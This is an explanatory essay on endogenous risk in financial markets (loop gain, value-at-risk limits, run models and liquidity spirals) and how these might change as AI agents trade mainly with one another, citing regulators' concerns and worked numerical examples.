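# Endogenous risk when AI agents transact mainly with other AI agents

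## Endogenous risk and what changes when AI agents deal with each other

Endogenous risk is risk that the participants in a system create or amplify by reacting to one another. Exogenous shocks, such as news about a company's earnings or a storm that shuts a port, come from outside the system. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, drew this distinction for financial markets, which face both. Their central thesis was that endogenous risk does the most damage.

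An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, selling, negotiating or filing without a person approving each step. When agents deal mainly with other agents, each one acts on prices, orders and documents that other agents have produced, and the others then respond to its actions. Well before AI agents existed, economists used cases involving people or simple programs to work out how such feedback loops behave.

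### The Millennium Bridge

Danielsson and Shin begin with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened on 10 June 2000. Many thousands of people came to walk across it, and within moments it was swaying so hard that some of them clung to the side-rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months.

Sideways vibration, not weight, made the bridge sway. Engineers with shaking machines found that vibration at 1 hertz, or one cycle per second, set off the sway. People take about two strides a second, and each stride pushes sideways with a force of around 25 newtons, to the left on the left foot and to the right on the right. Each walker's sideways push therefore repeats once a second, the frequency that the engineers identified. When people walk independently, one person's push to the left tends to cancel another's to the right, and the chance that a thousand of them fall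 into step is close to zero. Danielsson and Shin presume that Arup, the engineering firm, left the effect out for this reason.

But the walkers did not move independently. When the deck moved, they all shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. Their combined push moved the deck further, so they had to adjust more, and the sway kept growing after the gust of wind that started it had passed. Once people react to the bridge, the probability that they end up in step is close to one. In Arup's later tests, each extra walker added only slightly to the movement until there were 156 on the bridge. When ten more joined, the movement increased much more sharply.

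Danielsson and Shin argue that risk is endogenous when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect it, as happens in markets. They compare markets to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do, and criticize standard risk management for treating markets like roulette, where past spins are a fair guide to future ones. They accept that the roulette view does little harm in orderly markets, but it fails in a crisis, when a firm needs its risk model.

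### What a price does

A price has two roles. Danielsson (2024), in *Endogenous Risk*, a set of lecture slides, lists them: prices reflect fundamentals, meaning the income and assets that make something worth owning, and they are also "an imperative for action". A fall in price is information about value. It also brings some holders closer to a limit at which they have to sell, whatever they believe about value. Many firms have handed that decision to an automated risk rule, a program that cuts a position when measured volatility or losses pass a limit. (How such rules loosen in calm periods and tighten together in bad ones is a matter for the theory of shared risk limits.)

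In an example from Danielsson, a bank holds $1,000 of an asset, 100 units at $10 each, funded with $800 of debt and $200 of its own money. Its assets may not exceed five times its own money. A lender could impose the same limit by requiring a 20% margin, which is the share of a position that a trader must fund itself. If the price drops to $9, the holding is worth $900 and the debt is still $800, so the bank's own money halves to $100. Its assets are now nine times its own money, and it has to sell $400 worth to get back to five times.

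The sale lowers the price further, by an amount that depends on liquidity, which is how easily something can be sold without moving its price. With the price impact Danielsson assumes, the first sale takes the price from $9 to $8.60, which causes another loss and a smaller sale, until the price settles at about $8.49. The bank ends with 43 units instead of 100. An outside shock caused the first dollar of the fall, and the bank's selling to stay within its limit caused the other 51 cents. A loop in which losses or rising margins force sales, and the sales lower prices and cause more losses, is called a liquidity spiral.

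### Loop gain

The strength of any such loop comes down to one number. Loop gain, written k, is the size of the further move that one unit of movement provokes through participants' reactions. Suppose an outside shock moves the price by D. Reactions add kD, reactions to that add k²D, and the total is

D + kD + k²D + k³D + … = D/(1 − k), for k between 0 and 1.

With no reactions, a 1% fall stays at 1%. It becomes 2% at k = 0.5, 5% at k = 0.8 and 10% at k = 0.9. At k = 1 or above, the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of things to sell or an exchange halts trading. The gain can also be negative if enough participants buy when the price falls. At k = −0.5, for example, the same formula turns a 1% shock into a fall of about 0.7%.

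Real loops rarely have a constant k. In Danielsson's example, the first dollar of decline causes a further 40 cents of decline, so k is 0.4, but in the next round k is only about 0.22 because the bank has less left to sell. The total decline is what a constant k of about one third would produce. In a panic, k may rise instead as buyers withdraw.

A moderate k is hard to detect from outside. With 150 people on it, the Millennium Bridge looked much like a bridge with a minor vibration. Danielsson says the same of trading rules that sell on losses, where the destabilising behaviour stays invisible until activity crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. When a market's k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 1/(1 − k) rises from 2 to 10, making the market five times as sensitive to shocks. In a quiet month, there may be hardly any shocks to reveal the change.

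### When prices and records stop tracking the facts

A price, a credit score or a medical claim should track a fact outside itself, such as an asset's fundamental value or the care a patient received. That fact is the ground truth. Decoupling is a lasting gap between the ground truth and what a system shows, sustained by participants' responses to one another.

Many gaps between price and value are not decoupling. If a share worth $100 trades at $101 in the morning and $99 at noon, the gaps are ordinary noise, with errors that point in different directions and fade. If a program misreads an earnings report and sells at $90, the price will recover as long as others know the share is worth more and buy it. The mistake becomes decoupling if the others treat the sale as news and lower their own estimates, so that the next sale at $90 looks like confirmation. If the company really has lost a tenth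 of its value, $90 is the right price, however sharply the price fell.

Endogenous risk and decoupling can also occur separately. If news justifies a 1% fall in a market with k = 0.8 and the price drops 5%, four of those five percentage points are endogenous. If the price then recovers within the hour, there was amplification but no lasting decoupling. Decoupling can also happen without volatility. If a hospital's agent drafts the billing record and an insurer's agent checks the bill against that same draft, the file could look orderly for years while drifting away from the treatment patients received, and alarms tied to volatility would not detect it.

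Identifying decoupling therefore requires measuring the ground truth independently of the loop. This is easy in a laboratory market, where the experimenter sets what the asset pays. In a stock market, though, fundamental value is itself an estimate, so people who agree on every recorded trade can still disagree about whether the price was wrong.

### What AI agents might change

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority forecasts in *The Mills Review* that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risk will shift from harm within a single firm to system-wide harm. This forecast combines several claims about AI agents, which need separate tests because their predictions differ.

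**Speed.** Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agentic AI brings new risks primarily because of "the ability for something to be done at pace", according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, is similarly concerned that banks and regulators would have less time to respond if deposits and investments moved faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, were already active in the Flash Crash of 2010. The formula for the total fall, D/(1 − k), where D is the initial fall and k is the size of each round of reaction relative to the one before, does not include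 time. If the initial fall is 1 point and k = 0.8, the fall has reached 4.6 of its eventual 5 points after ten rounds of reaction, whether a round takes a day or a second. Faster agents make the fall deeper only if they also raise k, most plausibly by finishing before slower buyers arrive. The hypothesis therefore has a weak form, that the same falls happen sooner, and a strong form, that falls become bigger, and evidence for the weak form does not establish the strong one.

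**Shared models and data.** Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that agents which respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in stress. The underlying statistical idea is correlated error, the part of the agents' mistakes that they share and that averaging therefore doesn't remove. If 100 agents each misjudge a value by about 10%, and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 1%. If a quarter of the variance in those errors is common to all of them, the average is off by about 5%, and adding more agents barely helps. This example doesn't show how large the common part would be for real trading agents, which may share a base model but have different instructions, data and positions.

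**Few people may be able to step in.** This would affect how long an episode lasts and where it stops, more than how it starts. Feedback loops among people often end because someone suspends the rule that drives them. Danielsson and Shin recount that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% market fall. When share prices were falling again in the summer of 2002, the regulator diluted the test to head off forced sales of shares. Both measures worked over days, through institutions that a regulator could contact. Breeden thinks that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, and raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches instead.

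**Outputs that become inputs.** In 1936, Keynes compared investing to a beauty contest in which players try to guess what average opinion will expect average opinion to be. Human traders have always watched one another like this, but some also visit the factory or call a customer, which brings in outside facts. If one agent's summary of a company becomes a second agent's source, and the second agent's trade becomes a signal for a third, the first agent can mistake its own error, when it comes back, for independent support. Of the four mechanisms, this one leads most directly to decoupling, because no step has to involve the ground truth. Gaps should therefore last longer where agents get more of their information from each other.

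AI agents may instead panic less than people. An agent has no savings to lose and no colleagues shouting around it, and its owner can instruct it to buy whenever the price drops below a calculated value. Enough such agents could push k down, perhaps below zero. This conjecture is untested, and lack of fear alone does not prevent a crash. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, funds worth around $100 billion, about 3% of the market, followed portfolio insurance, a formula that dictated selling as prices fell. Danielsson and Shin count that crash as a classic example of endogenous risk. They also expect little feedback where traders are small or hold diverse positions. An agent's calm should therefore matter less than what it does when the price falls and how many others do the same.

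### How far adoption has gone

The best public data come from finance, where AI agents mostly advise. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In payments and online shopping, people had mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves, while technology firms, payment systems and merchants worked on automating that step.

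Five months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that AI agents had grown more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "multi-agent dynamics". It also said that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter, the committee still regarded the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited.

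The most detailed numbers come from the Bank of England's survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down the results for the 105 firms that answered in full. About 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The sample is small and the firms describe themselves, but the largest trading houses fit the pattern. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*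 (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times.

Some surveys give a much higher figure. CIO Dive, a trade news site, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy. The gap is probably due largely to different definitions of "autonomous". An agent that pays invoices under a fixed rule is autonomous on a loose definition, and would count towards the Bank's 46% but not its 2%.

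The same survey bears somewhat indirectly on the hypothesis about shared models. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Two banks can run different models on the same rented servers, so the 79% is a better measure of exposure to a common outage than of a tendency to trade alike.

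Official concern about AI trading agents has grown faster than their use. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The later warning doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because it concerns what could happen rather than current conditions. Because so few firms let agents trade on their own authority, financial markets have produced almost no record of AI agents reacting to each other at scale, and most of the direct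 evidence comes from simulated markets.

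## Theory: shared risk limits that turn calm into sudden selling

Danielsson's bank had to sell when it lost money because its assets could not exceed a fixed limit of five times its own money. Many financial firms also work under a limit that tightens when the market becomes more volatile, which can force them to sell before they have lost anything.

### A limit that moves with volatility

Value at risk is the loss that a position should exceed with only a small probability over a set period, such as a 1% chance over one day. If returns follow a bell curve, value at risk is a fixed multiple of volatility, the standard deviation of returns. A value-at-risk limit requires a firm to have enough equity (its own money) to cover that loss.

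Suppose a bank has $10 million of equity and holds the largest position its risk limit allows, so that 3 × volatility × position = equity. At a volatility of 4%, it holds $10 million/(3 × 0.04), or $83.3 million. At 6%, it can hold only $55.6 million. If volatility rises from 4% to 6%, the bank has to sell $27.8 million, a third of its position, even though its equity hasn't changed.

Suppose that each $10 million sold lowers the price by 1%, and that the bank still gets the old price for what it sells. The sale then lowers the price by 2.8%, the remaining holding loses $1.5 million, and equity drops to $8.5 million. With volatility still at 6%, the bank can now hold at most $47.0 million, so it sells another $7.0 million. But the sudden price drop may also raise measured volatility. If volatility rises to 7%, the bank can hold only $40.3 million and must sell $13.7 million instead. The loop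 gain k, here the size of this second sale divided by the size of the first, is about 0.25 if volatility stays at 6% and 0.5 if it rises to 7%.

### Volatility as a fixed point

*Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2011) models a whole banking sector that follows such a rule. In the simplest version of the model, banks and value investors trade one risky asset. Value investors, such as households and pension funds, buy more as the price falls relative to a benchmark. Banks are risk-neutral, meaning they want the highest expected return and don't mind volatility in itself. Any volatility they add therefore has to come from the risk limit rather than from fear.

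The limit is ασD ≤ V, where D is the banks' position, V is their equity, σ is volatility and α is the number of standard deviations that equity must cover. As long as the asset's expected return exceeds the interest rate, banks hold as much of it as the limit allows, which is D = V/(ασ).

An investor with risk aversion g would hold D = V × (excess return)/(gσ²), where the excess return is the expected return minus the interest rate. This equals the banks' position when g = α × (excess return)/σ. The excess return per unit of volatility is the Sharpe ratio, so the banks trade as if their risk aversion were α times the Sharpe ratio. After the banks lose capital, they have to sell, and value investors buy the assets only at a lower price, which raises the Sharpe ratio. With α = 3, a rise in the Sharpe ratio from 0.3 to 0.6 lifts the banks' apparent risk aversion from 0.9 to 1.8, even though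 their preferences haven't changed.

The banks choose positions according to the volatility they expect, and their trading then affects the volatility that occurs. In equilibrium the two have to match, which makes volatility a fixed point: a value that, if everyone expects it, comes true. As Danielsson and colleagues put it for VoxEU, banks that believe trouble is ahead act in ways that bring it about, even if the outside shocks are no larger than usual. In the model, the condition is

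σ = ησ_z + (V/(α²δ)) × (σ + V × dσ/dV).

The term ησ_z is the volatility that would exist without banks. Inside the last bracket, σ reflects gains and losses that change the banks' capital and so their demand. The term V × dσ/dV reflects changes in the volatility they expect, which loosen or tighten the limit. Solving the equation gives

σ(V) = ησ_z × (α²δ/V) × exp(−α²δ/V) × Ei(α²δ/V).

- σ(V) is the volatility of the asset when the banks' total equity is V.
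- σ_z is the size of the outside shocks to value investors' demand, and η scales them. Their product is fundamental volatility.
- α is the multiple in the limit, which was 3 in the example of the single bank.
- δ measures the size of the value-investor sector, so α²δ/V is its size relative to the banks.
- Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function that software can evaluate: Ei(w) = −∫ e^(−u)/u du, with u running from −w to infinity.

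Danielsson and colleagues plot volatility against bank capital, V, for α = 2.7, δ = 6 and fundamental volatility of 45%. With almost no bank capital, volatility is 45%, because the banks are too small to affect the price. It peaks at about 67% when V is around 14, where banks are big enough to move the price but have so little capital that a fall makes them sell. It then drops to about 35% at V = 40 and about 9% at V = 80, because well-capitalised banks can absorb shocks by buying what value investors want to sell.

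Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the same result as a demand curve that slopes upward. Buyers normally want more of an asset when it gets cheaper, but poorly capitalised banks want less because the price fall has reduced their equity. A bank that loses money on one asset also sells others, so the prices of assets with unrelated fundamentals start to fall together. Lenders may raise margins at the same time, which adds a separate credit loop.

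### Why risk builds up while volatility is low

A bank at its limit has leverage, or assets divided by equity, of D/V = 1/(ασ), where σ is volatility and α is a fixed multiple. When volatility halves, permitted leverage doubles. For example, two banks at their limits each have $10 million of equity and an α of 3. The bank in a market with 4% volatility holds $83.3 million of assets, while the bank in a calmer market with 2% volatility holds $166.7 million. Bad news then lowers the price by 3% in both markets.

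| | Volatility 4% | Volatility 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the news | $83.3m | $166.7m |
| Loss | $2.5m | $5.0m |
| Equity left | $7.5m | $5.0m |
| Position the limit now allows | $62.5m | $83.3m |
| Forced sale | $18.3m | $78.3m |

The same news forces a sale more than four times as large in the calmer market. If the news also raises volatility in that market from 2% back to 4%, the forced sale grows to $120 million. Each bank obeyed its limit throughout, and its risk report looked best just before the sale.

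Rising prices help create the calm by adding to the banks' equity. The banks can then buy more and absorb more of the day-to-day shocks, which lowers volatility and loosens the limit again. In one simulation, Danielsson and colleagues applied identical outside shocks to two markets, one with risk-limited banks and one without them. With the banks, the price rose much further and then crashed harder. They link this to Hyman Minsky's hypothesis that stability breeds instability, and to the central banker Andrew Crockett's suggestion that risk grows in booms and only materialises in recessions.

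The formal model supports only part of this story. It implies that low volatility goes with high leverage, but not that vulnerabilities build up the longer the calm lasts. *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2009), which presents an earlier version of the model, acknowledges that total bank equity is its only state variable. Two markets with the same equity therefore behave identically in the model, even if one has been calm for ten years and the other for ten days. The idea that vulnerabilities build up over time is an addition to the model that can be tested against historical data on volatility and crises.

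Evidence from the banks is mixed. The 2011 paper reproduces quarterly data on the five large stand-alone US investment banks of the time, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Their leverage rose when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank, as a value-at-risk rule would imply. Mizrach (2013), in *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, also judged the data from Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs consistent with the model. But Bear Stearns seems not to have reached its value-at-risk limit until it began to shed assets in the summer of 2007, whereas banks in the model are always at their limit. Bear Stearns also had some risk off its balance sheet. Its exposure to special purpose entities, separate companies set up to hold assets, grew from 3.5% to 11.3% of its assets between February 2005 and May 2007.

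Mizrach also asked whether the model's jump in volatility is big enough to explain the crisis of 2007 to 2009, given how small the subprime mortgage sector was. In the 2011 formula, volatility peaks at about 1.48 times its fundamental level, whatever values α and δ take. It can rise much more from a calm starting point, from 9% to 67% in the plotted example, but only if the banks lose more than four fifths of their capital. The risk limit alone therefore seems too weak to turn a modest loss into a crisis of that size.

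### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance is an older example of a shared rule. Before the 1987 crash, funds used this formula to imitate a put option, a contract that pays out when prices fall. They sold shares when the market fell and bought again when it rose. In a simplified version, a fund worth $100 million wants never to drop below $80 million, and it keeps three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the difference is $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million of shares, so it sells $12 million of its remaining $54 million.

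That works for one small fund, because someone else takes the other side. By October 1987, many large funds had adopted the same strategy. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official task force on the crash recalls that investors were hedging $60–90 billion of shares this way, somewhat less than the $100 billion that Danielsson and Shin cite. The insurers mostly sold stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index, instead of the shares. On 19 October, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, one adviser, Wells Fargo, sold about $2.1 billion of these futures for clients hedging this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells a Major Index Trader in Stock Crash* (1987). When futures trading became disorderly, one insurer switched to selling shares and sold almost $1.1 billion from General Motors' portfolio in thirteen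 blocks of two million shares each, according to Financial History (2018).

How much portfolio insurers deepened the crash is still disputed. Critics argued that the insurers' sales pushed down futures prices, that arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, and that the lower share prices triggered more insurance sales. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, rejected this "cascade theory" as the origin of the crash. Its *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributes the fall to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions. Trading data also show that most of the selling came from other strategies. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* puts portfolio insurance at 12–24% of the selling volume in S&P 500 futures, and index arbitrage at about 9% of volume on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 October.

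But the regulator's conclusion is about what started the fall, and a loop can deepen a fall it didn't start. Shares of volume also don't show how strong the loop was, since some of the other sellers may have sold only because they saw prices dropping or expected the insurers to keep selling.

### AI agents that can run or stay

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) apply the theory of runs to AI. They assume that financial firms maximise profit as long as they don't go bankrupt. When survival is in doubt, each firm's basic choice is whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or to stay. Running is a strategic complement, meaning that each firm gains more from running when more of the others run. An AI engine that judges a shock to be manageable should stay, and may even buy what others are selling in panic. If it concludes that a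 crisis is coming, it should run before anyone else, because the first seller gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt.

In their model, a share a of traders runs, and a crisis follows if a reaches θ, the strength of the financial system. A trader who runs gets 0, while one who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing the position, and receives b if there is no crisis. Each trader has a slightly noisy signal of θ. A trader who is indifferent between running and staying treats every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the chance of no crisis is θ and staying is worth bθ − c on average. Setting this equal to 0 gives the threshold θ* = c/b, below which traders run. If b is twice c, traders run on any system that could not survive the departure of half of them.

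Speed enters as the chance of getting out. An AI agent that tries to run always succeeds, while a human succeeds with probability p. If μ is the share of traders that are AI agents, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

The term in square brackets is the share of the market that would get out if everyone tried. With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 in an all-human market and 0.40 when half the traders are AI agents. A system with a strength of 0.35 would therefore suffer a run in the mixed market but not in the all-human one. Humans also have more reason to run early when they know faster agents may leave first. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

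That forecast about timing comes from their wider argument, since the model doesn't include time. The formula is also less convincing when μ is close to 1. It treats every AI agent as certain to exit, even if all the traders are AI agents. But if a successful exit depends on being faster than the others, some of them must be last. An all-AI market could then have much the same threshold as an all-human one but reach the outcome sooner.

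More precise private signals leave θ* unchanged but narrow the range in which some agents run and others stay. Fewer agents run when the system is sound, and nearly all run when it is weak. If the agents also rely on the same public data, and those data are precise enough relative to what each knows privately, there can be several equilibria. A run may then happen because each agent expects the others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore predict that ordinary days will be calmer and bad days more extreme.

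They also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis has features that past data do not contain. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption of precise signals. Agents that misread an unfamiliar shock in different ways may not all run at once, but agents that share training data and misread the shock in the same way could run from a sound system, or keep buying in one that is about to fail. The model treats agents as rational maximisers, so it cannot show how real AI agents would respond, though experiments on runs can.

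One proposed remedy, which follows directly from the game, is for a central bank to commit in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices have dropped by a certain amount. Agents then gain nothing from a joint run that pays only if prices drop further. Discretionary help, which central banks usually prefer, might arrive too late.

### One learning trader among rational investors

*Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) studies a loop that arises from learning, without a risk limit or a run. In its market, rational investors trade with one large program that uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after every result. The program's state is one number, Q, its estimated advantage of buying over selling. After a return R, Q becomes (1 − λ)Q + 2λR, where λ is the learning rate. The factor of 2 arises because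 the program counts both the gain from buying and the loss it would have made by selling.

Good news about dividends raises the price, which raises Q, which makes the program buy and raises the price again. If the price moves by s for each unit of Q, then

volatility = (volatility without the program)/(1 − 2λs).

This is the amplification formula 1/(1 − k) with k = 2λs. Faster learning or a larger program raises k. If k reached 1, no price would balance supply and demand. Amplification is strongest when Q is near zero, because a program that is neutral between buying and selling changes its demand most in response to a new return.

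Investors can nevertheless be better off. In the basic version, the rational investors understand how the program learns and profit from its predictable trades. Banerjee and Szydlowski then add investors who trade to offset risks elsewhere in their finances. In their main example, three quarters of the rational investors want to sell the asset for this reason and a quarter want to hold it. The selling lowers the price, and the program learns that buying is profitable. Sellers then get a better price, while the investors who used to buy from them lose because they now compete with the program. On average the rational investors gain, and they gain more as the program grows. Volatility also rises, so a regulator that looked only at volatility would miss the gain.

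The result depends on who else is in the market. In these welfare calculations, the program makes up at most about a third of the market, and the rest are investors who know how it learns or can infer it almost at once from prices. The model doesn't cover a market made up mostly of learning programs, which would have few such investors to profit from the programs' mistakes or limit them.

### Agents without leverage, or with different limits

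If agents could trade only with their own money, the bank with $10 million of equity could hold at most $10 million of the asset. At 6% volatility, a three-standard-deviation loss would be $1.8 million, far below its equity, and the risk limit would not constrain the bank until volatility passed 33%. Banks would therefore not always be at their limit, so the formula D = V/(ασ) would not hold, and neither would the apparent risk aversion derived from it. A price fall would shrink the bank's position and equity by the same percentage, so it would not have to sell to restore the ratio between them.

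Borrowing less protects agents only from limits that compare losses with total equity. Suppose an owner lets an unleveraged agent put at most 12% of its equity at risk. The agent can invest all $10 million at 4% volatility but only $6.7 million at 6%, so when volatility rises it sells a third of its position, as the leveraged bank did. The insured funds in 1987 could become forced sellers without borrowing, and Banerjee and Szydlowski's program has no leverage limit. In the run model, less borrowing would help by reducing c, the cost of staying. If c/b fell from 0.5 to 0.2 for half of the traders and everyone could exit equally well, the threshold would drop from 0.5 to 0.35.

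The model of Danielsson and colleagues also assumes that every bank has the same α, so only the banks' total capital matters. If α varied, it would also matter which banks held the capital, and the closed-form solution would no longer apply. Banks would still be forced to sell, however. With the same equity, a bank with a multiple of 3 starts with a position of $83.3 million and a bank with a multiple of 5 starts with $50 million, but both cut their positions by a third when volatility rises from 4% to 6%. *What happens when you regulate risk?*, by Zigrand and Danielsson, allows institutions to differ in wealth, risk preferences and how closely regulators supervise them. In its model, risk limits make one form of systemic crisis less likely but still make prices more volatile and amplify falls.

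The loop is weaker when agents estimate volatility over different periods, or when some have room below their risk limits. An agent that estimates volatility over two years will barely react to a bad week that forces an agent with a ten-day window to sell. An agent well below its limit can buy what the others have to sell. If AI agents all estimate volatility from the same recent data and use their limits fully, giving each a different multiple would do little to stop them from selling at the same time.

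## Theory: how falling prices and shrinking credit feed each other

A bank with a risk limit sells because of its own rule, but a trader who borrows is also subject to the lender's rule, which the lender can tighten while prices are falling. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) models a market in which traders need credit to keep trading smooth, and lenders decide how much to lend by looking at prices.

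### Who trades, who lends and how lenders set margins

Customers in the model want to buy or sell for reasons of their own. Their orders cancel out overall, but sellers sometimes arrive a day before the matching buyers. Speculators, such as dealers and hedge funds, then buy from the sellers and sell to the buyers the next day. Financiers lend them the purchase price minus the margin and hold the asset as collateral. The total margin on the speculators' positions cannot exceed their capital.

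Speculators with plenty of capital buy until the price equals fundamental value. If they run short of capital, the price stays below fundamental value until the late buyer arrives. Brunnermeier and Pedersen measure illiquidity by the size of this gap.

A financier sets the margin equal to the asset's value at risk, the loss that has only a small chance, say 1%, of being exceeded. The size of the margin depends on what the financier knows. In the paper's numerical example, the price starts at $130 and volatility is normally $10 per period. Each dollar of change in fundamental value adds $0.30 to the next period's volatility, because large moves tend to cluster. Suppose bad news lowers the fundamental value by $10, to $120. If the price also falls to $120, the margin is 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × 10), or about $30 a share, where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that covers 99% of outcomes.

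Suppose that impatient sellers push the price down to $110. A financier who knows that the asset is still worth $120 expects a $10 rebound. Because the rebound would cushion the loan against losses, this financier cuts the margin to about $20. A financier who sees only prices treats the whole $20 fall as news about the asset's value, expects more volatility, and raises the margin to 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × 20), or about $37. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call margins destabilizing when they can rise with illiquidity. They consider the second case more realistic because lenders mostly estimate volatility from past prices. In October 1987, the margin on a stock index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

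### The price response, term by term

Suppose speculators lose money on some unrelated business while customers are selling. If the speculators are already at their funding limit, the price of the asset responds by

∂p₁/∂η₁ = 1 / [ (2/(γσ₂²)) × m₁ + (∂m₁/∂p₁) × x₁ − x₀ ].

- ∂p₁/∂η₁ is the fall in the price for each dollar of capital that speculators lose.
- 2/(γσ₂²) is the number of shares that the two customers in the market hold back when the price drops by a dollar. They hold back fewer if they are more risk-averse (a higher γ) or expect more volatility (a higher σ₂).
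- m₁ is the margin per share, so a speculator who loses a dollar has to give up 1/m₁ shares.
- (∂m₁/∂p₁) × x₁ is the effect of changing margins on the speculators' current position, x₁. It is negative if financiers raise margins when the price falls.
- x₀ is the number of shares that speculators already held, on which they lose money as the price falls.

Suppose the first term is 10. With constant margins and no earlier holdings, each dollar of lost capital lowers the price by 10 cents. If speculators already hold three shares, the denominator shrinks to 7 and the price falls by about 14 cents. The loss spiral causes the extra 4 cents. A margin term of −3 alone would have the same effect through the margin spiral. With both, the denominator is 4 and the price falls by 25 cents, so the two spirals together add 15 cents, compared with about 4 for each alone.

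The expression is the amplification formula 1/(1 − k) in another form. The loop gain k is minus the sum of the two spiral terms, divided by the first term. In this example, k is 0.3 with one spiral and 0.6 with both. If speculators have capital to spare, the formula doesn't apply, and a small loss has no effect on the price.

### Both spirals in a single account

A trader with $10 million of equity and a 20% margin can hold a $50 million position, $40 million of it borrowed. If the price falls by 5%, the position is worth $47.5 million and equity drops to $7.5 million. At a 20% margin, that equity supports only $37.5 million, so the trader has to sell $10 million. If the lender also raises the margin to 25%, the same equity supports only $30 million, and the trader has to sell $17.5 million. During the 1987 crash, one New York bank raised its margin from 20% to 25% for some of its borrowers.

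Suppose that every $5 million sold lowers the price by 1%, after the trader has sold at the old price. If the margin stays at 20%, the first sale lowers the price another 2%, and the trader has to sell $3 million more. If the lender has raised the margin to 25%, the first sale is larger and lowers the price another 3.5%, but the second sale is only $3.15 million as long as the margin stays at 25%. The single increase therefore enlarges the first sale but leaves later ones about the same size as before. If the lender responds to the second price fall by raising the margin again, to 30%, the second sale is $7.45 million. A margin spiral therefore needs a lender who keeps raising the margin, whereas a loss spiral continues under a fixed contract.

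### Why liquidity can vanish suddenly and everywhere

In the paper's numerical example, speculators have $900 of capital and customers want to sell them 30 shares worth $120 each. At a margin of about $30 a share, the speculators have just enough capital to buy them all. The price can settle at $120, but it can also settle at about $94, where margins are so high that speculators can't afford to buy enough shares to raise it. If the speculators then lose $150, a sixth of their capital, they can fund only about 25 shares at $120. The price can no longer settle at $120 and has to jump to a much lower level, although the asset is worth as much as before.

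Liquidity can drop suddenly because, over some range of prices, a lower price makes speculators buy less. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that, whichever way the market settles between the two outcomes, there must be a point as speculators' capital runs down at which a tiny further loss causes a large drop in liquidity. Speculators who foresee this keep some capital in reserve and ask for a discount in advance, so the possibility of a squeeze can depress prices before anyone hits a limit.

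The same capital supports many assets, which is why they become illiquid together. In the model, the gap between an asset's price and its value is

gap = m × (φ − 1),

where m is the asset's margin and φ is what an extra dollar of capital is worth to speculators. With φ at 1.05, an asset with a $10 margin trades $0.50 from its value and one with a $40 margin trades $2 from it. If speculators lose money elsewhere and φ rises to 1.20, the gaps grow to $2 and $8. Neither asset has had any news. The volatile asset suffers more because it ties up more capital, so the model also produces a flight to quality, in which risky assets become especially hard to sell.

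Evidence from market-making firms supports this part of the theory. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Coughenour and Saad's study of specialists, the firms that made markets in assigned stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. The liquidity of stocks handled by the same firm moved together more than that of other stocks, and the effect was stronger for firms with less capital.

### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

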